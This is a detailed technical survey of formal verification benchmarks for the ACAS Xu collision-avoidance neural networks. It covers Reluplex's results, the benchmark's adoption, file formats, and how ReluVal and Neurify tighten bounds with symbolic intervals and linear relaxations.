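| Yices | 2 | 1, 37 |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040, 9,780 |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |

Katz and colleagues say the SMT solvers did poorly because they don't support ReLUs directly and use exact arithmetic, which is slow. Gurobi solved three queries and was faster than Reluplex on them. Its logs showed that it finished quickly unless it had to split, in which case it ran out of time.

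The comparison is less conclusive than the scores suggest. All eight queries had the answer SAT, so the test measured how quickly each program found an example and not whether it could prove that none existed. The way that Katz and colleagues wrote the ReLUs for Gurobi probably also put it at a disadvantage. For a unit with incoming sum x and output y ≥ 0, they introduced a switch b that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive, and required

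- x ≤ M·b
- y ≤ M·b
- −M·(1 − b) ≤ x − y ≤ M·(1 − b)

where M is a very large number. With b = 1 this forces y = x, and with b = 0 it forces y = 0. But solvers of this kind start by allowing b to take fractional values. At b = ½ all the limits are about M/2, so x and y are practically unrelated, and the solver learns almost nothing about the unit until it splits. A smaller M for each unit, calculated from the bounds on its incoming sum, would have tied the two variables together more closely.

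Still, Reluplex handled larger networks than earlier dedicated tools, which, according to Katz and colleagues, had handled only very small ones, such as networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

### Results for the ten properties

The table gives the results by property. "Deepest nesting" is the largest number of splits inside one another, averaged over the networks in that row.

| Property | Networks | Verdict | Total time (seconds) | Average per network | Splits | Deepest nesting |
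|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 41 | holds (UNSAT) | 394,517 | 2.7 hours | 1,522,384 | 47 |
| φ1 | 4 | timeout | – | – | – | – |
| φ2 | 1 | holds (UNSAT) | 463 | 8 minutes | 88,388 | 55 |
| φ2 | 35 | violated (SAT) | 82,419 | 39 minutes | 284,515 | 44 |
| φ3 | 42 | holds (UNSAT) | 28,156 | 11 minutes | 52,080 | 22 |
| φ4 | 42 | holds (UNSAT) | 12,475 | 5 minutes | 23,940 | 21 |
| φ5 | 1 | holds (UNSAT) | 19,355 | 5.4 hours | 58,914 | 46 |
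| φ6 | 1 | holds (UNSAT) | 180,288 | 50 hours | 548,496 | 50 |
| φ7 | 1 | timeout | – | – | – | – |
| φ8 | 1 | violated (SAT) | 40,102 | 11 hours | 116,697 | 69 |
| φ9 | 1 | holds (UNSAT) | 99,634 | 28 hours | 227,002 | 48 |
| φ10 | 1 | holds (UNSAT) | 19,944 | 5.5 hours | 88,520 | 49 |

The times add up to 877,353 seconds, or about ten days and four hours, excluding the five timeouts, for which Katz and colleagues give no times. The total appears to count machine time rather than elapsed time. Katz said in a lecture that φ5 took less than an hour and a half on four machines, which matches the table's 19,355 seconds only if that figure is the sum over all four.

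Running time varied widely between properties. The 84 instances of φ3 and φ4 make up half of the benchmark but took less than 5% of the running time, while the five solved instances of φ5, φ6, φ8, φ9 and φ10 took 41%. The size of the input region explains some of this, since φ6 covers about 20,000 times as much of the domain as φ3. But φ5 has an even smaller region than φ3 and took almost 30 times as long as an average φ3 instance. One reason is that φ5 needs four queries where φ3 needs one. Another is probably that φ5 requires one particular advisory, while φ3 allows any of the four turns and so can be proved with looser bounds.

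The nesting depth shows how many ReLUs Reluplex left unsplit. Even for φ8, the deepest chain had 69 splits, less than a quarter of the 300 ReLUs. Only φ3 and φ4 stayed below 30, the 10% that Katz and colleagues mention, but the nesting column records the longest chain in each run, and most chains may have been much shorter. Pruning mattered just as much, since a full tree of 47 nested splits, the average depth for φ1, would have about 140 trillion branches, while Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network.

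The one network that satisfied φ2 took 88,388 splits and 463 seconds, or about 190 splits per second, while the rate in every other row with a verdict is between 1.8 and 4.5. Katz and colleagues do not comment on the difference, and either the split count or the time may be a mistake.

Engineers had divided the system into 45 networks to make it faster in flight. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) note in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* that this also made each network easier to verify. In their early experiments, networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones.

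### The violations of φ2 and φ8

φ2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested. In each violation, COC has the highest of the five scores, so the network advises a turn to avoid a much slower aircraft more than ten miles away. Katz and colleagues nevertheless judged this acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, they explain, and all 36 networks apply when the ownship is already turning. A network may therefore continue the turn even though the intruder is far away.

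This explains why a turn can score better than COC, but not why φ2 is violated. A violation requires all four turns to score at least as well as COC, including those in the opposite direction to the current turn. The preference for repetition also doesn't fit the violations of φ2 that MathWorks found on networks whose previous advisory was COC, where it should have favored COC. The scores may be so close together when the intruder is this distant that small compression errors change their order. Whatever the cause, accepting the violations was a judgment about the property rather than a result of the verification.

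After 11 hours, Reluplex found a violation of φ8, an input for which the network N2,9 advises neither COC nor continuing the weak left turn. The lookup table gives different advice for that input, so the fault lay in the network's imitation of the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it. Reluplex confirmed the problem with an exact input, but a single counterexample does not show how large the faulty region is.

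### Robustness around single points

Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could change the advisory. They call a network *δ-locally robust* at a point if it gives the same advisory for every input that differs from that point by at most δ in each coordinate. The networks take normalized inputs, so δ is presumably in normalized units. A δ of 0.1 would then allow changes of about 6,000 feet in distance, 36 degrees in each angle and 110 to 120 feet per second in each speed.

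In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested one network at five arbitrary points, using five values of δ, which sets the size of the region around each point, from 0.01 to 0.1. All five points were robust at 0.01 and 0.025. Three remained robust up to 0.1, but at the other two Reluplex found a different advisory from 0.05 upwards. Larger regions took much longer to verify. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds at 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. They explain that a small region lets Reluplex settle many ReLUs through their bounds alone.

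This kind of test covers only the area around each chosen point. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version, which requires any two nearby inputs in a whole region to receive similar scores. Checking it requires two copies of the network in one query, which doubles the number of ReLUs. Reluplex could do this only for networks with a few dozen units.

### Rounding errors

Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex algorithm is sound and complete, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Their program used ordinary floating-point numbers, which computers round to about 16 digits. They estimated that exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. A large network can require millions of pivots, and the numerators and denominators can grow long.

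To limit rounding error, Reluplex tries to avoid pivots that divide by very small numbers. After every 5,000 pivots, it also puts the current values of the nonbasic variables into the original equations and adds up the differences between the results and the current values of the basic variables. If the sum exceeds 10⁻⁶, the program rebuilds the current tableau from the original one. Rebuilding takes far fewer pivots than the program first used to reach that tableau, so it accumulates less rounding error. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds.

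Katz and colleagues say that these measures increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness. This matters most for the 130 instances in which the property held, because they have no counterexample to check by running the network. If rounding moves a bound just past zero, Reluplex may treat an unstable ReLU as stable and discard a case that contains a violation, and the final answer would not show the mistake. Later researchers found that numerical errors can make verifiers return wrong answers.

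To address rounding errors, the 2017 paper proposed either repeating the decisive calculations in exact arithmetic or having the verifier produce a proof that a separate program can check. A year later, Katz still described soundness under rounding as an open question for most verification techniques.

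## Why did other researchers adopt this benchmark?

Few of the papers that use the ACAS Xu networks explain the choice in detail. Judging from their experiments, researchers seem to have chosen the networks mainly for their availability and difficulty, and probably less for their connection to flight safety. Katz and colleagues had published both the networks and their code, and the instances were much harder than earlier test cases but still solvable.

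### Test cases before 2017

*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) traces attempts to verify neural networks to the early 2000s, mostly in aviation. It dates the first automated checks to 2010, when Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, who also co-wrote the survey, used SMT solvers to prove that a network's output stays within a given range. The networks' hidden units computed a smooth curve instead of a ReLU, and Pulina and Tacchella replaced the curve with straight pieces. If the solver returned a counterexample that the real network did not produce, they refined the pieces and tried again.

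The networks verified in early work were tiny. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) puts those of 2010 at fewer than 10 neurons, and Katz and colleagues report that by 2012 the method had reached networks with at most 20 hidden units. *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers* (2011) concluded that the resulting formulas were hard for the solvers of the time.

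The blog post *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* (2016) criticized the case study in this early work because the network was very small, its output range was a dull thing to verify, and the function it had learned could probably be worked out analytically. That function gave the position of a robot arm's end from the angles of its joints. The ACAS Xu networks avoid these problems because they have 300 hidden units, their properties describe recognizable encounters, and they imitate a table for which nobody has a simple formula.

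*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced the verifier Planet and two more test sets in the same year as Reluplex. One test set has 500 instances on a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The network has six inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 19 units. The other test set has seven properties of a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Planet often timed out on the harder digit properties.

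Other researchers asked whether small changes to an image could change its classification. They could analyze much larger networks, but with weaker guarantees. According to Katz and colleagues, Bastani and colleagues (2016) considered only regions so small that no ReLU changes state, while Huang and colleagues (2016) replaced each region with a finite set of points.

This line of work also produced few instances on which more than one verifier was tested. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer) later listed 19 benchmarks from the papers behind 13 verifiers. Seven of the benchmarks use MNIST images, and only two of those had been used to test more than one verifier. Five verifiers had been tested on ACAS Xu, the most for any benchmark. Two of them were Reluplex and its successor Marabou, and the other three came from other groups.

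### DeepSafe

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017), one of the first papers to reuse the networks, aimed to find regions in which a network should give the same advisory throughout. It did not use the ten properties. Two of its four authors had also worked on Reluplex, so this was not independent adoption.

One study used a single network and 2,662,704 inputs with known advisories, about 2% of the lookup table's 120 million entries. A clustering algorithm grouped nearby inputs and kept dividing any group that contained more than one advisory, which produced 7,100 clusters with at least two inputs. The study then defined a ball around each cluster's center, with a radius equal to the average distance of the cluster's inputs from the center. Reluplex checked whether the network could choose any of the other four advisories within that ball.

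With a limit of 12 hours per cluster, they tried the 40 densest:

| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Safe against all four other advisories | 18 |
| Safe against some, timeout on the rest | 9 |
| Timeout on everything | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |
| Not reported | 4 |

The proofs cover a smaller region than the word "safe" suggests, because Reluplex cannot express Euclidean distance and instead used the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. The region where this sum is at most r lies inside the Euclidean ball of radius r, but in five dimensions it fills only about 5% of the ball's volume.

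The connection to a real system was useful here because experts could judge whether a counterexample mattered. For the six clusters with counterexamples, the networks' developers suggested holding the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft at values typical of the cluster, and two clusters then had no counterexample. Experts confirmed that the counterexamples in the other four were real errors but considered them borderline cases of little importance.

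### The first comparison of verifiers

In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, which first appeared in 2017, Bunel and colleagues ran several verifiers on the same instances. They describe this as the first experimental comparison of such methods. They used Ehlers's vehicle-collision set, a new set based on MNIST, and 188 ACAS Xu instances. The later competition used 186 ACAS Xu instances, and they do not explain their own count.

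They expressed every method as branch and bound. Extra layers first reduce each property to a single output, which is negative exactly when the input violates the property. The verifier then searches for the output's lowest possible value. If it proves that the output stays positive throughout a subproblem, it discards that subproblem. If it finds an input with a negative output, the property is false.

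To calculate bounds, Planet and the new methods use a *linear relaxation*, which replaces an unstable ReLU with linear limits that contain its graph. If the incoming sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the output y must satisfy

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

These limits form a triangle. For l = −1 and u = 1, they allow an output of up to 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. If a split raises l to −0.2, that maximum falls to about 0.17. Planet builds its relaxation once, while Bunel and colleagues rebuilt it for every subproblem, which takes longer but gives tighter bounds.

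| Method | What it splits | Relaxation | Seconds per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | ReLUs | built once | 0.0015 |
| MIPplanet (the solver Gurobi with Planet's bounds) | ReLUs | Gurobi's own | 0.017 |
| Reluplex | ReLUs | looser than Planet's | 0.30 |
| reluBaB | ReLUs | rebuilt each time | 1.69 |
| BaB | longest side of the input box | rebuilt each time | 2.11 |
| BaBSB | side that promises the best bound | rebuilt each time | 1.81 |

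Each method ran on one processor core with a two-hour limit per instance. Reluplex, the best of the existing methods, solved 149 of the 188 ACAS Xu instances (79.26%). BaBSB solved 185 (98.40%), each within one hour, and matched Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time. Although BaBSB spent six times as long on each subproblem, it examined far fewer.

Splitting inputs instead of ReLUs made little difference by itself, since BaB and reluBaB performed similarly. Rebuilding the relaxation and choosing which input to split by quickly estimating the resulting bounds both helped a great deal.

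The comparison may slightly understate Reluplex's performance. Some of the extra layers compute a maximum, which Reluplex could handle only as additional ReLUs. Reluplex had also averaged 2.7 hours on φ1, so the two-hour limit excluded many proofs that it could complete.

### Which reasons the papers support

The clearest evidence is for public availability as a reason for adoption. Bunel and colleagues built their collection from test cases that others had released, and ran the public versions of Reluplex and Planet. They found no open-source program for methods based on mixed-integer programming, so they wrote their own. Shriver and colleagues wanted to include two image benchmarks but could not find published copies.

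The difficulty of ACAS Xu is also a documented reason for its adoption. Bunel and colleagues say that its deeper networks are useful for showing how well a method scales, and their results support this. ACAS Xu was of intermediate difficulty in their experiments and separated the methods clearly. Most verifiers solved the whole vehicle-collision set in about ten seconds, so it hardly distinguished between them, while no method solved more than half of the new MNIST set.

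The mixture of true and false properties was useful in practice, although none of these papers gives it as a reason for choosing the benchmark. Planet solved none of the violated ACAS Xu instances, because it reports a counterexample only after it has fixed the state of every ReLU. A benchmark with only true properties would have hidden this weakness. The instances that Reluplex left undecided probably attracted researchers too, since solving them was an obvious way to show progress, but this is also an inference.

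For Bunel and colleagues, the Reluplex program was a better baseline than its published running times. Times from different computers are hard to compare, so they ran the program again on their own machine.

The evidence that researchers chose the benchmark for its physical meaning is mixed. Gopinath and colleagues stress that the system is safety-critical, and they consulted its developers. Bunel and colleagues say only that the properties come from "some specification describing various scenarios". Some descriptions even get the networks' size wrong. Each network has 300 ReLUs in total, but *DeepSafe* gives its network eight hidden layers of 300 ReLUs each, and Leofante and colleagues count 1,800 ReLUs.

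### The file-format problem

The files were public, but anyone with a different verifier had to translate the networks and write the properties again. Katz and colleagues had stored the networks in their own text format and had written each property into a separate version of Reluplex. Bunel and colleagues wrote converters between the Reluplex and Planet formats, and other researchers converted the networks for their own tools.

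| Verifier | Network format | Where the property goes |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | its own NNET format | in the verifier's code |
| Neurify | a different NNET format | in the verifier's code |
| Planet, BaB, BaBSB | RLV | in the same RLV file |
| Marabou | Reluplex's NNET or ONNX | in a Python script |
| nnenum | ONNX | in a Python script |

Each translation was also a chance to make a mistake, for example in a bound or in the conversion to normalized units.

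ONNX, a general file format for neural networks, solved part of the problem. Common machine-learning programs can export to it, but verifiers differ in which of its operations they support. This is only a minor obstacle for the ACAS Xu networks, which need little more than weighted sums and ReLUs. But ONNX does not describe the properties to be verified.

Shriver and colleagues therefore wrote DNNV, which takes an ONNX network and a property in a small Python-based language and translates both for any of 13 verifiers. If a verifier accepts only certain kinds of property, DNNV moves the condition into the network. For φ3, which forbids COC, the added layers could compute

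s = ReLU(y_COC − y_weak left) + ReLU(y_COC − y_weak right) + ReLU(y_COC − y_strong left) + ReLU(y_COC − y_strong right).

The property is violated when no turn scores lower than COC, which is exactly when the sum s is zero, so the verifier only has to show that s is always positive. DNNV also runs the network on every counterexample to confirm it. Of 223 combinations of verifier and benchmark that could in principle work, 68 worked without DNNV and 166 with it.

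VNN-LIB is the property format of the yearly competition VNN-COMP. Verifiers read VNN-LIB files directly, without a translator. Its syntax is based on the input language of SMT solvers. An ACAS Xu file names the inputs X_0 to X_4 and the scores Y_0 to Y_4, and lists the inequalities that define a violation. A complete instance consists of this file and the network in ONNX format.

The formats alone do not explain why only some benchmarks spread. The verifier Neurify came with a benchmark based on a self-driving network called DAVE, whose properties were also written in the verifier's code. Shriver and colleagues say that no other verifier had used it because of this format. But researchers converted ACAS Xu despite the same problem, probably because it was simpler. The DAVE network has 10,276 neurons and includes convolutional layers, which Reluplex, for example, does not support. Many of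 the DAVE benchmark's input regions are also not boxes.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the networks outside the competition, often to test methods for problems other than the original one. In *MUC-G4*, Li and Li (2025) studied how to re-verify a network after compression. They rounded the weights of all 45 networks and checked φ1 and φ2, which they chose so that they could include every network.

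Li and Li's verifier splits ReLUs, and when a combination of active and inactive states leads to a contradiction, it looks for the smallest contradictory part of that combination. It then tests whether these conflicts also hold in the compressed network. All of them held in 17.4% of cases, and at least 95% of them held in another 76.8%. Reusing them made verification about 14 times faster on average than with a basic solver they had written themselves, so the result does not show that the method would speed up a leading verifier.

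In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), Li, Chen and two colleagues calculate guaranteed limits on the probability that a property holds, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. They assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution and divide the input space into boxes. The lower limit is the total probability of the boxes they can prove safe, and the upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of those they can prove unsafe.

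Li and colleagues tested φ2 on nine networks. For N1,6, their method gave a probability range of 98.5% to 100% after 124 seconds without parallel computing. An earlier tool, ProbStar, took 2,840 seconds and gave a range of 93.4% to 99.7%. The new method's range was narrower on all nine networks, although they had tuned its settings on N1,6. They also trained versions of the networks with a smooth function in place of the ReLU, to show that their method does not depend on ReLUs.

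Their paper reverses φ2, describing it as a rule against advising COC when it is a rule against giving COC the highest score. COC is the sensible advice in that region, so the high probabilities suggest that the calculation used the original condition. The error doesn't affect a comparison of speed and precision, provided that both tools checked the same condition.

Boniol and colleagues needed a baseline for their own method of compressing the tables of the ACAS Xu standard, a use closer to the networks' original purpose. Their 2026 paper compares five of the networks with those tables.

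## How did ReluVal and Neurify make the checks faster?

In 2018, researchers at Columbia University published two verifiers that replace most of Reluplex's linear programming with matrix multiplication. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReluVal, which calculates a range for each score and cuts the input region into smaller boxes if the ranges are too wide to decide whether the property holds. Later that year, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced Neurify, which calculates tighter ranges and can also split ReLUs.

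Both verifiers decided all ten properties, including φ7, on which Reluplex had run out of time. The papers report average speedups over Reluplex of 200 and 5,000 times, but neither average follows from the published running times. Part of the gain came from using several processor cores.

### Intervals and the dependency problem

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If a lies in [0, 1] and b in [2, 3], then b − a lies in [1, 3]. A network only multiplies by fixed weights, adds and applies ReLUs, so interval arithmetic can turn ranges for its inputs into ranges for its scores in one pass. The calculated ranges always contain the true ones, which makes the method sound, but they can be far too wide.

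Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], and two hidden units. One unit receives 2x + 3y and the other x + y. Both sums are always positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, and the output is the difference between the two. The property to prove is that the output is at most 20. Plain intervals give

- 2x + 3y: 11 to 27
- x + y: 5 to 11
- output: 11 − 11 = 0 to 27 − 5 = 22

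The upper limit of 22 is too high to prove the property, but no input reaches it. The sum 2x + 3y is 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, while x + y is 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent even though they share their inputs. This is the *dependency problem*, and it gets worse with every layer.

Keeping the formulas gives an output of (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16, so the property holds.

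### Carrying formulas through a network

ReluVal stores a *symbolic interval* for every unit: a lower formula L and an upper formula U, both linear in the network's inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, each formula consists of five coefficients and a constant. In the first layer, L and U are the same before the ReLU. From then on, the sign of each weight w determines which formula of the previous layer to use:

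- new U = Σ w·U (where w > 0) + Σ w·L (where w < 0) + bias
- new L = Σ w·L (where w > 0) + Σ w·U (where w < 0) + bias

The formulas switch places for negative weights because multiplying by a negative number turns the largest value into the smallest.

At each ReLU, ReluVal calculates the highest and lowest values of both formulas within the box. This is easy, because a linear formula always has its extremes at corners. There are three cases:

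- U is never positive: the unit is inactive, and both formulas become 0.
- L is never negative: the unit is active, and both formulas pass through unchanged.
- Otherwise the unit may be unstable. L becomes 0. U stays a formula if it is positive throughout the box, and otherwise becomes a constant, its highest value.

Replacing a formula with a constant brings the dependency problem back. A small network from Wang, Pei and colleagues' poster for *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* can show by how much. Its inputs x and y both lie in [0, 1]. Hidden unit A receives 2x − 3y, unit B receives x + 4y, and the output f is the sum of the two units. A's incoming sum ranges from −3 to 2, so A is unstable, and ReluVal knows only that its output is between 0 and 2. This gives

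f ≤ 2 + x + 4y ≤ 7.

The true maximum is 5, at x = y = 1, where A is inactive.

### Bisecting the input region

If the ranges rule out a violation, ReluVal stops checking the box. If not, it runs the network on a sample point, by default the middle of the box, and reports SAT if that point violates the property. Otherwise it cuts the box in half along one input and repeats the procedure on both halves, up to a preset depth.

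Bunel and colleagues had also found input splitting effective on these networks, but their methods solved linear programs for every box and took about two seconds on each. ReluVal only has to pass formulas through the network once, then make a second pass backward to choose where to cut.

Wang and colleagues prove that cutting every side of a box into N equal parts reduces their limit on the error N-fold. With five inputs, halving every side produces 32 boxes, so cutting only the side that matters most takes much less computation. With enough cuts, the error can be made as small as desired, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it reaches zero. If a property holds with no margin, for example because the highest COC score in φ1's region is exactly 1,500, ReluVal could keep bisecting until it reaches its depth limit, so it is not strictly complete.

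To choose a side, ReluVal works backwards from the output and calculates a range for its derivative with respect to each input. An active ReLU multiplies the derivative by 1, an inactive one by 0, and an unstable one by the interval [0, 1]. For the poster's network this gives

- derivative with respect to x: 1 + 2·[0, 1] = [1, 3]
- derivative with respect to y: 4 − 3·[0, 1] = [1, 4]

For each input, ReluVal multiplies the largest absolute value of the derivative by the width of the input's range, then cuts the input with the largest product. In the first example, with output x + 2y, the products are 1 × 2 = 2 for x and 2 × 4 = 8 for y, so it cuts y. Even with plain intervals, this narrows the output range from [0, 22] to [2, 20], which is just enough to prove the property. Cutting x instead would have given [1, 21], which is too wide to prove it.

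ReluVal also tests whether a derivative is always positive or always negative within a box. If it is, the output reaches its extremes at the two ends of that input's range, so ReluVal checks only those ends. In the poster's network, both derivatives are always positive, so the maximum is at x = y = 1, and ReluVal gets the exact answer of 5 without cutting the box.

The shortcut works directly for a limit on one score, as in φ1. But φ3 compares COC with several turns. One turn might score better than COC at one end of the range and a different turn at the other end, while COC has the best score somewhere in between. Checking the two ends therefore proves φ3 only if the same turn scores better than COC at both.

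The boxes are independent, so several threads can check them at once. Some parts of the input region need far more cuts than others, so a fixed division of work would soon leave most threads idle. ReluVal therefore moves boxes from busy threads to idle ones while it runs.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much each technique improved on plain intervals and simple bisection. Symbolic intervals reduced the average depth of bisection by up to 49% and the running time by 99.99%. The time falls more than the depth because each extra level can double the number of boxes. Choosing the most influential input cut the running time by up to 96%, while the shortcut for constant signs cut it by only 17%. They explain that the shortcut does not help while the boxes are large, because the derivative ranges are too imprecise.

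### ReluVal's results

The table compares total running times for each property. Wang and colleagues ran both programs on the same machine, and a ">" means Reluplex ran out of time on at least one network.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex (seconds) | ReluVal (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 45 | >443,561 | 14,603 | >30 |
| φ2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1.1 |
| φ3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 1.8 |
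| φ4 | 42 | 13,920 | 442 | 31 |
| φ5 | 1 | 23,213 | 217 | 107 |
| φ6 | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729 |
| φ7 | 1 | >86,400 | 9,240 | >9 |
| φ8 | 1 | 43,200 | 40 | 1,069 |
| φ9 | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 7 |
| φ10 | 1 | 23,683 | 11 | 2,165 |

The ReluVal paper left out two of the 36 networks for φ2 because Reluplex had returned false counterexamples for them. Reluplex's time for φ8 is within about a hundredth of a second of 12 hours, so this was probably a timeout too, although the paper does not mark it as one. The appendix gives φ10's range of θ for φ9, which is probably a copying error.

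According to the paper's abstract, ReluVal proved a property within four hours that Reluplex had failed to decide in more than five days. The abstract does not name the property, but the figures fit φ1, not φ7. For φ1, ReluVal took four hours and three minutes in total across all 45 networks, and Reluplex took 5.1 days. Katz and colleagues had already proved φ1 on 41 of these networks. For φ7, which Reluplex had never decided, ReluVal took two hours and 34 minutes, and Wang and colleagues stopped Reluplex after one day.

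ReluVal's running time probably depends more on the margin between the scores than on the size of the input region. It took 47 seconds on φ6 and more than four hours on φ9, although φ6 covers about 16,000 times as much of the domain. ReluVal can check a large region with a few boxes if COC clearly has the best score throughout, but it needs many boxes for a small region where the best two scores are close.

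φ2 is different because most of its instances are violated. Tighter ranges can show where no violation exists, but ReluVal still has to hit a violating input with one of its sample points. Reluplex, which searches for violations by repairing an assignment, took almost the same time.

Sampling found violations that another common method, the gradient-based attack, missed. This attack starts from a random input and moves step by step towards a violation. Wang and colleagues tested it on 40 violated instances that ReluVal had found. It succeeded on six of them with ten starting points, and on 24 of them with 50 starting points.

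ReluVal can also continue after the first violation to map the faulty region, which a single counterexample from Reluplex does not show. In one test, N4,1 had to advise strong right for an intruder slightly to the left, at any distance from 400 to 10,000 feet. ReluVal cut this range into about 262,000 pieces and proved that the network complied up to 6,402 feet but not beyond. The case is artificial because it sets the ownship's speed at 10 feet per second, below the minimum of 100 in the networks' domain.

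### How much of the speedup came from extra cores

Reluplex ran on one processor core, while ReluVal used several. The ReluVal paper describes an 8-core machine in one place and a 16-core server in another, and doesn't give the number of threads ReluVal used. Sixteen cores could make ReluVal up to 16 times faster, which is more than its total speedup over Reluplex on φ2, φ3 and φ9. If the cores gave the full 16-fold gain, the method itself would account for a factor of two on φ4 and about 300 on φ6.

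Over all ten properties, Reluplex took at least 13 days and ReluVal took 49 hours, a ratio of only 6.4. If ReluVal kept even eight cores busy, it may have used more total processor time than Reluplex did before its timeouts.

Later tests were more favorable. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) ran both programs on the same desktop computer, with eight processors for ReluVal. It tested each property on 45 networks, with a five-hour limit per network. The last column below divides the speedup by eight, the most the extra processors could have contributed.

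| Property | Reluplex (seconds) | ReluVal (seconds) | Speedup | Speedup ÷ 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | >462,208 | 467 | >990 | >124 |
| φ2 | >153,292 | 28,019 | >5.5 | >0.7 |
| φ3 | 28,454 | 759 | 37 | 4.7 |
| φ4 | 11,880 | 56 | 212 | 27 |

Much or most of the speedup on φ1, φ3 and φ4 therefore came from the method, but the extra processors could explain the whole speedup on φ2. *NNV* (2020), which gave every tool four cores, reports that its own approximate method was 547 times faster than Reluplex and 8 times faster than ReluVal on φ3. This implies that ReluVal was about 68 times faster than Reluplex, far more than the factor of 1.8 in the original paper.

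Reluplex's times changed little between the original paper and the desktop test, so the difference comes from ReluVal's times, which were 4 to 31 times longer in its own paper than on the desktop computer. The public program had probably improved since the paper.

### Neurify's relaxation

Neurify keeps ReluVal's two formulas per unit, but it places each unstable ReLU between two sloping lines rather than replacing the formulas with constants. Let z be the incoming sum, with bounds l < 0 < u, and let y be the unit's output.

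The upper line is the top edge of Planet's triangle, y ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), which is the lowest line with a value of at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u. It is farthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul / (u − l).

The triangle has two edges at the bottom, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, but a symbolic interval has room for only one lower formula. Neurify uses a line through the origin, y ≥ kz, and chooses the slope k to make the largest error as small as possible. The error is −kl at z = l and (1 − k)u at z = u. A steeper line increases the error at l and a flatter one increases it at u, so the best slope makes the two errors equal:

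−kl = (1 − k)u, and therefore k = u / (u − l).

The lower limit is then

y ≥ uz / (u − l),

which is parallel to the upper line and has the same maximum error, −ul / (u − l). With ReluVal's constants, 0 and u, the maximum error is u. Neurify multiplies this by −l / (u − l), which is always less than 1.

In the poster's network, unit A has l = −3 and u = 2, so the slope is 2/5:

| Method | Limits on A's output | Maximum error | Upper bound on f |
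|---|---|---|---|
| ReluVal's constants | 0 to 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Neurify's lines | 0.4z to 0.4z + 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| Exact | max(0, z) | 0 | 5 |

The bound of 5.8 comes from substituting z = 2x − 3y, which gives f ≤ 0.4(2x − 3y) + 1.2 + x + 4y = 1.8x + 2.8y + 1.2. Keeping the formula lets the −3y in A cancel part of the 4y in B, as it does in the real network.

The gain is largest for units that are nearly always active. With l = −0.2 and u = 2, the maximum error falls from 2 to 0.18, while with l = −3 and u = 0.2 it only falls from 0.2 to 0.19. Neurify's lower line can be worse than ReluVal's for negative z, because it drops below zero and a ReLU's output is never negative.

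After the first unstable units, L and U are different formulas, so Neurify calculates bounds for each and applies the upper line to U and the lower line to L. It leaves U unchanged if U is positive throughout the box, and sets the lower limit to 0 if L is never positive there.

Wang and colleagues report that the new relaxation removes on average about 60% more of the overestimate than symbolic intervals alone. They also prove that no other pair of lines has a smaller maximum error. But a NeurIPS reviewer of *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) pointed out that the smallest maximum error isn't necessarily the best goal for the lower line. If a unit is active in most of the boxes, a steeper lower line would be more accurate there. The upper line has no such trade-off, because no valid upper line is lower at any point between l and u.

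### Which ReLUs Neurify splits

If the relaxation is not enough to prove a property, Neurify can split unstable ReLUs. It again uses derivatives, this time to calculate how strongly each unstable ReLU's incoming sum influences the output, and splits the most influential ReLU first. Reluplex instead splits the ReLUs that it has repeatedly failed to repair.

Neurify calls a linear solver, lp_solve, to check whether the relaxed formulas still permit a violation. The solver receives the limits of the input region, any splits made so far and the condition for a violation. If it finds no solution, the property holds. If it finds an input that violates the property, Neurify runs the real network on that input, because the violation may exist only in the relaxation. If the real network doesn't violate the property there, Neurify splits another ReLU and calls the solver once for each of the two cases.

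On the poster's network, the property f ≤ 5.5 requires one split. The relaxed bound of 5.8 allows a violation at x = y = 1, but the real output there is 5. Neurify then splits A:

- A active (2x − 3y > 0): f = 3x + y, which stays below 3.67
- A inactive (2x − 3y ≤ 0): f = x + 4y, which is at most 5

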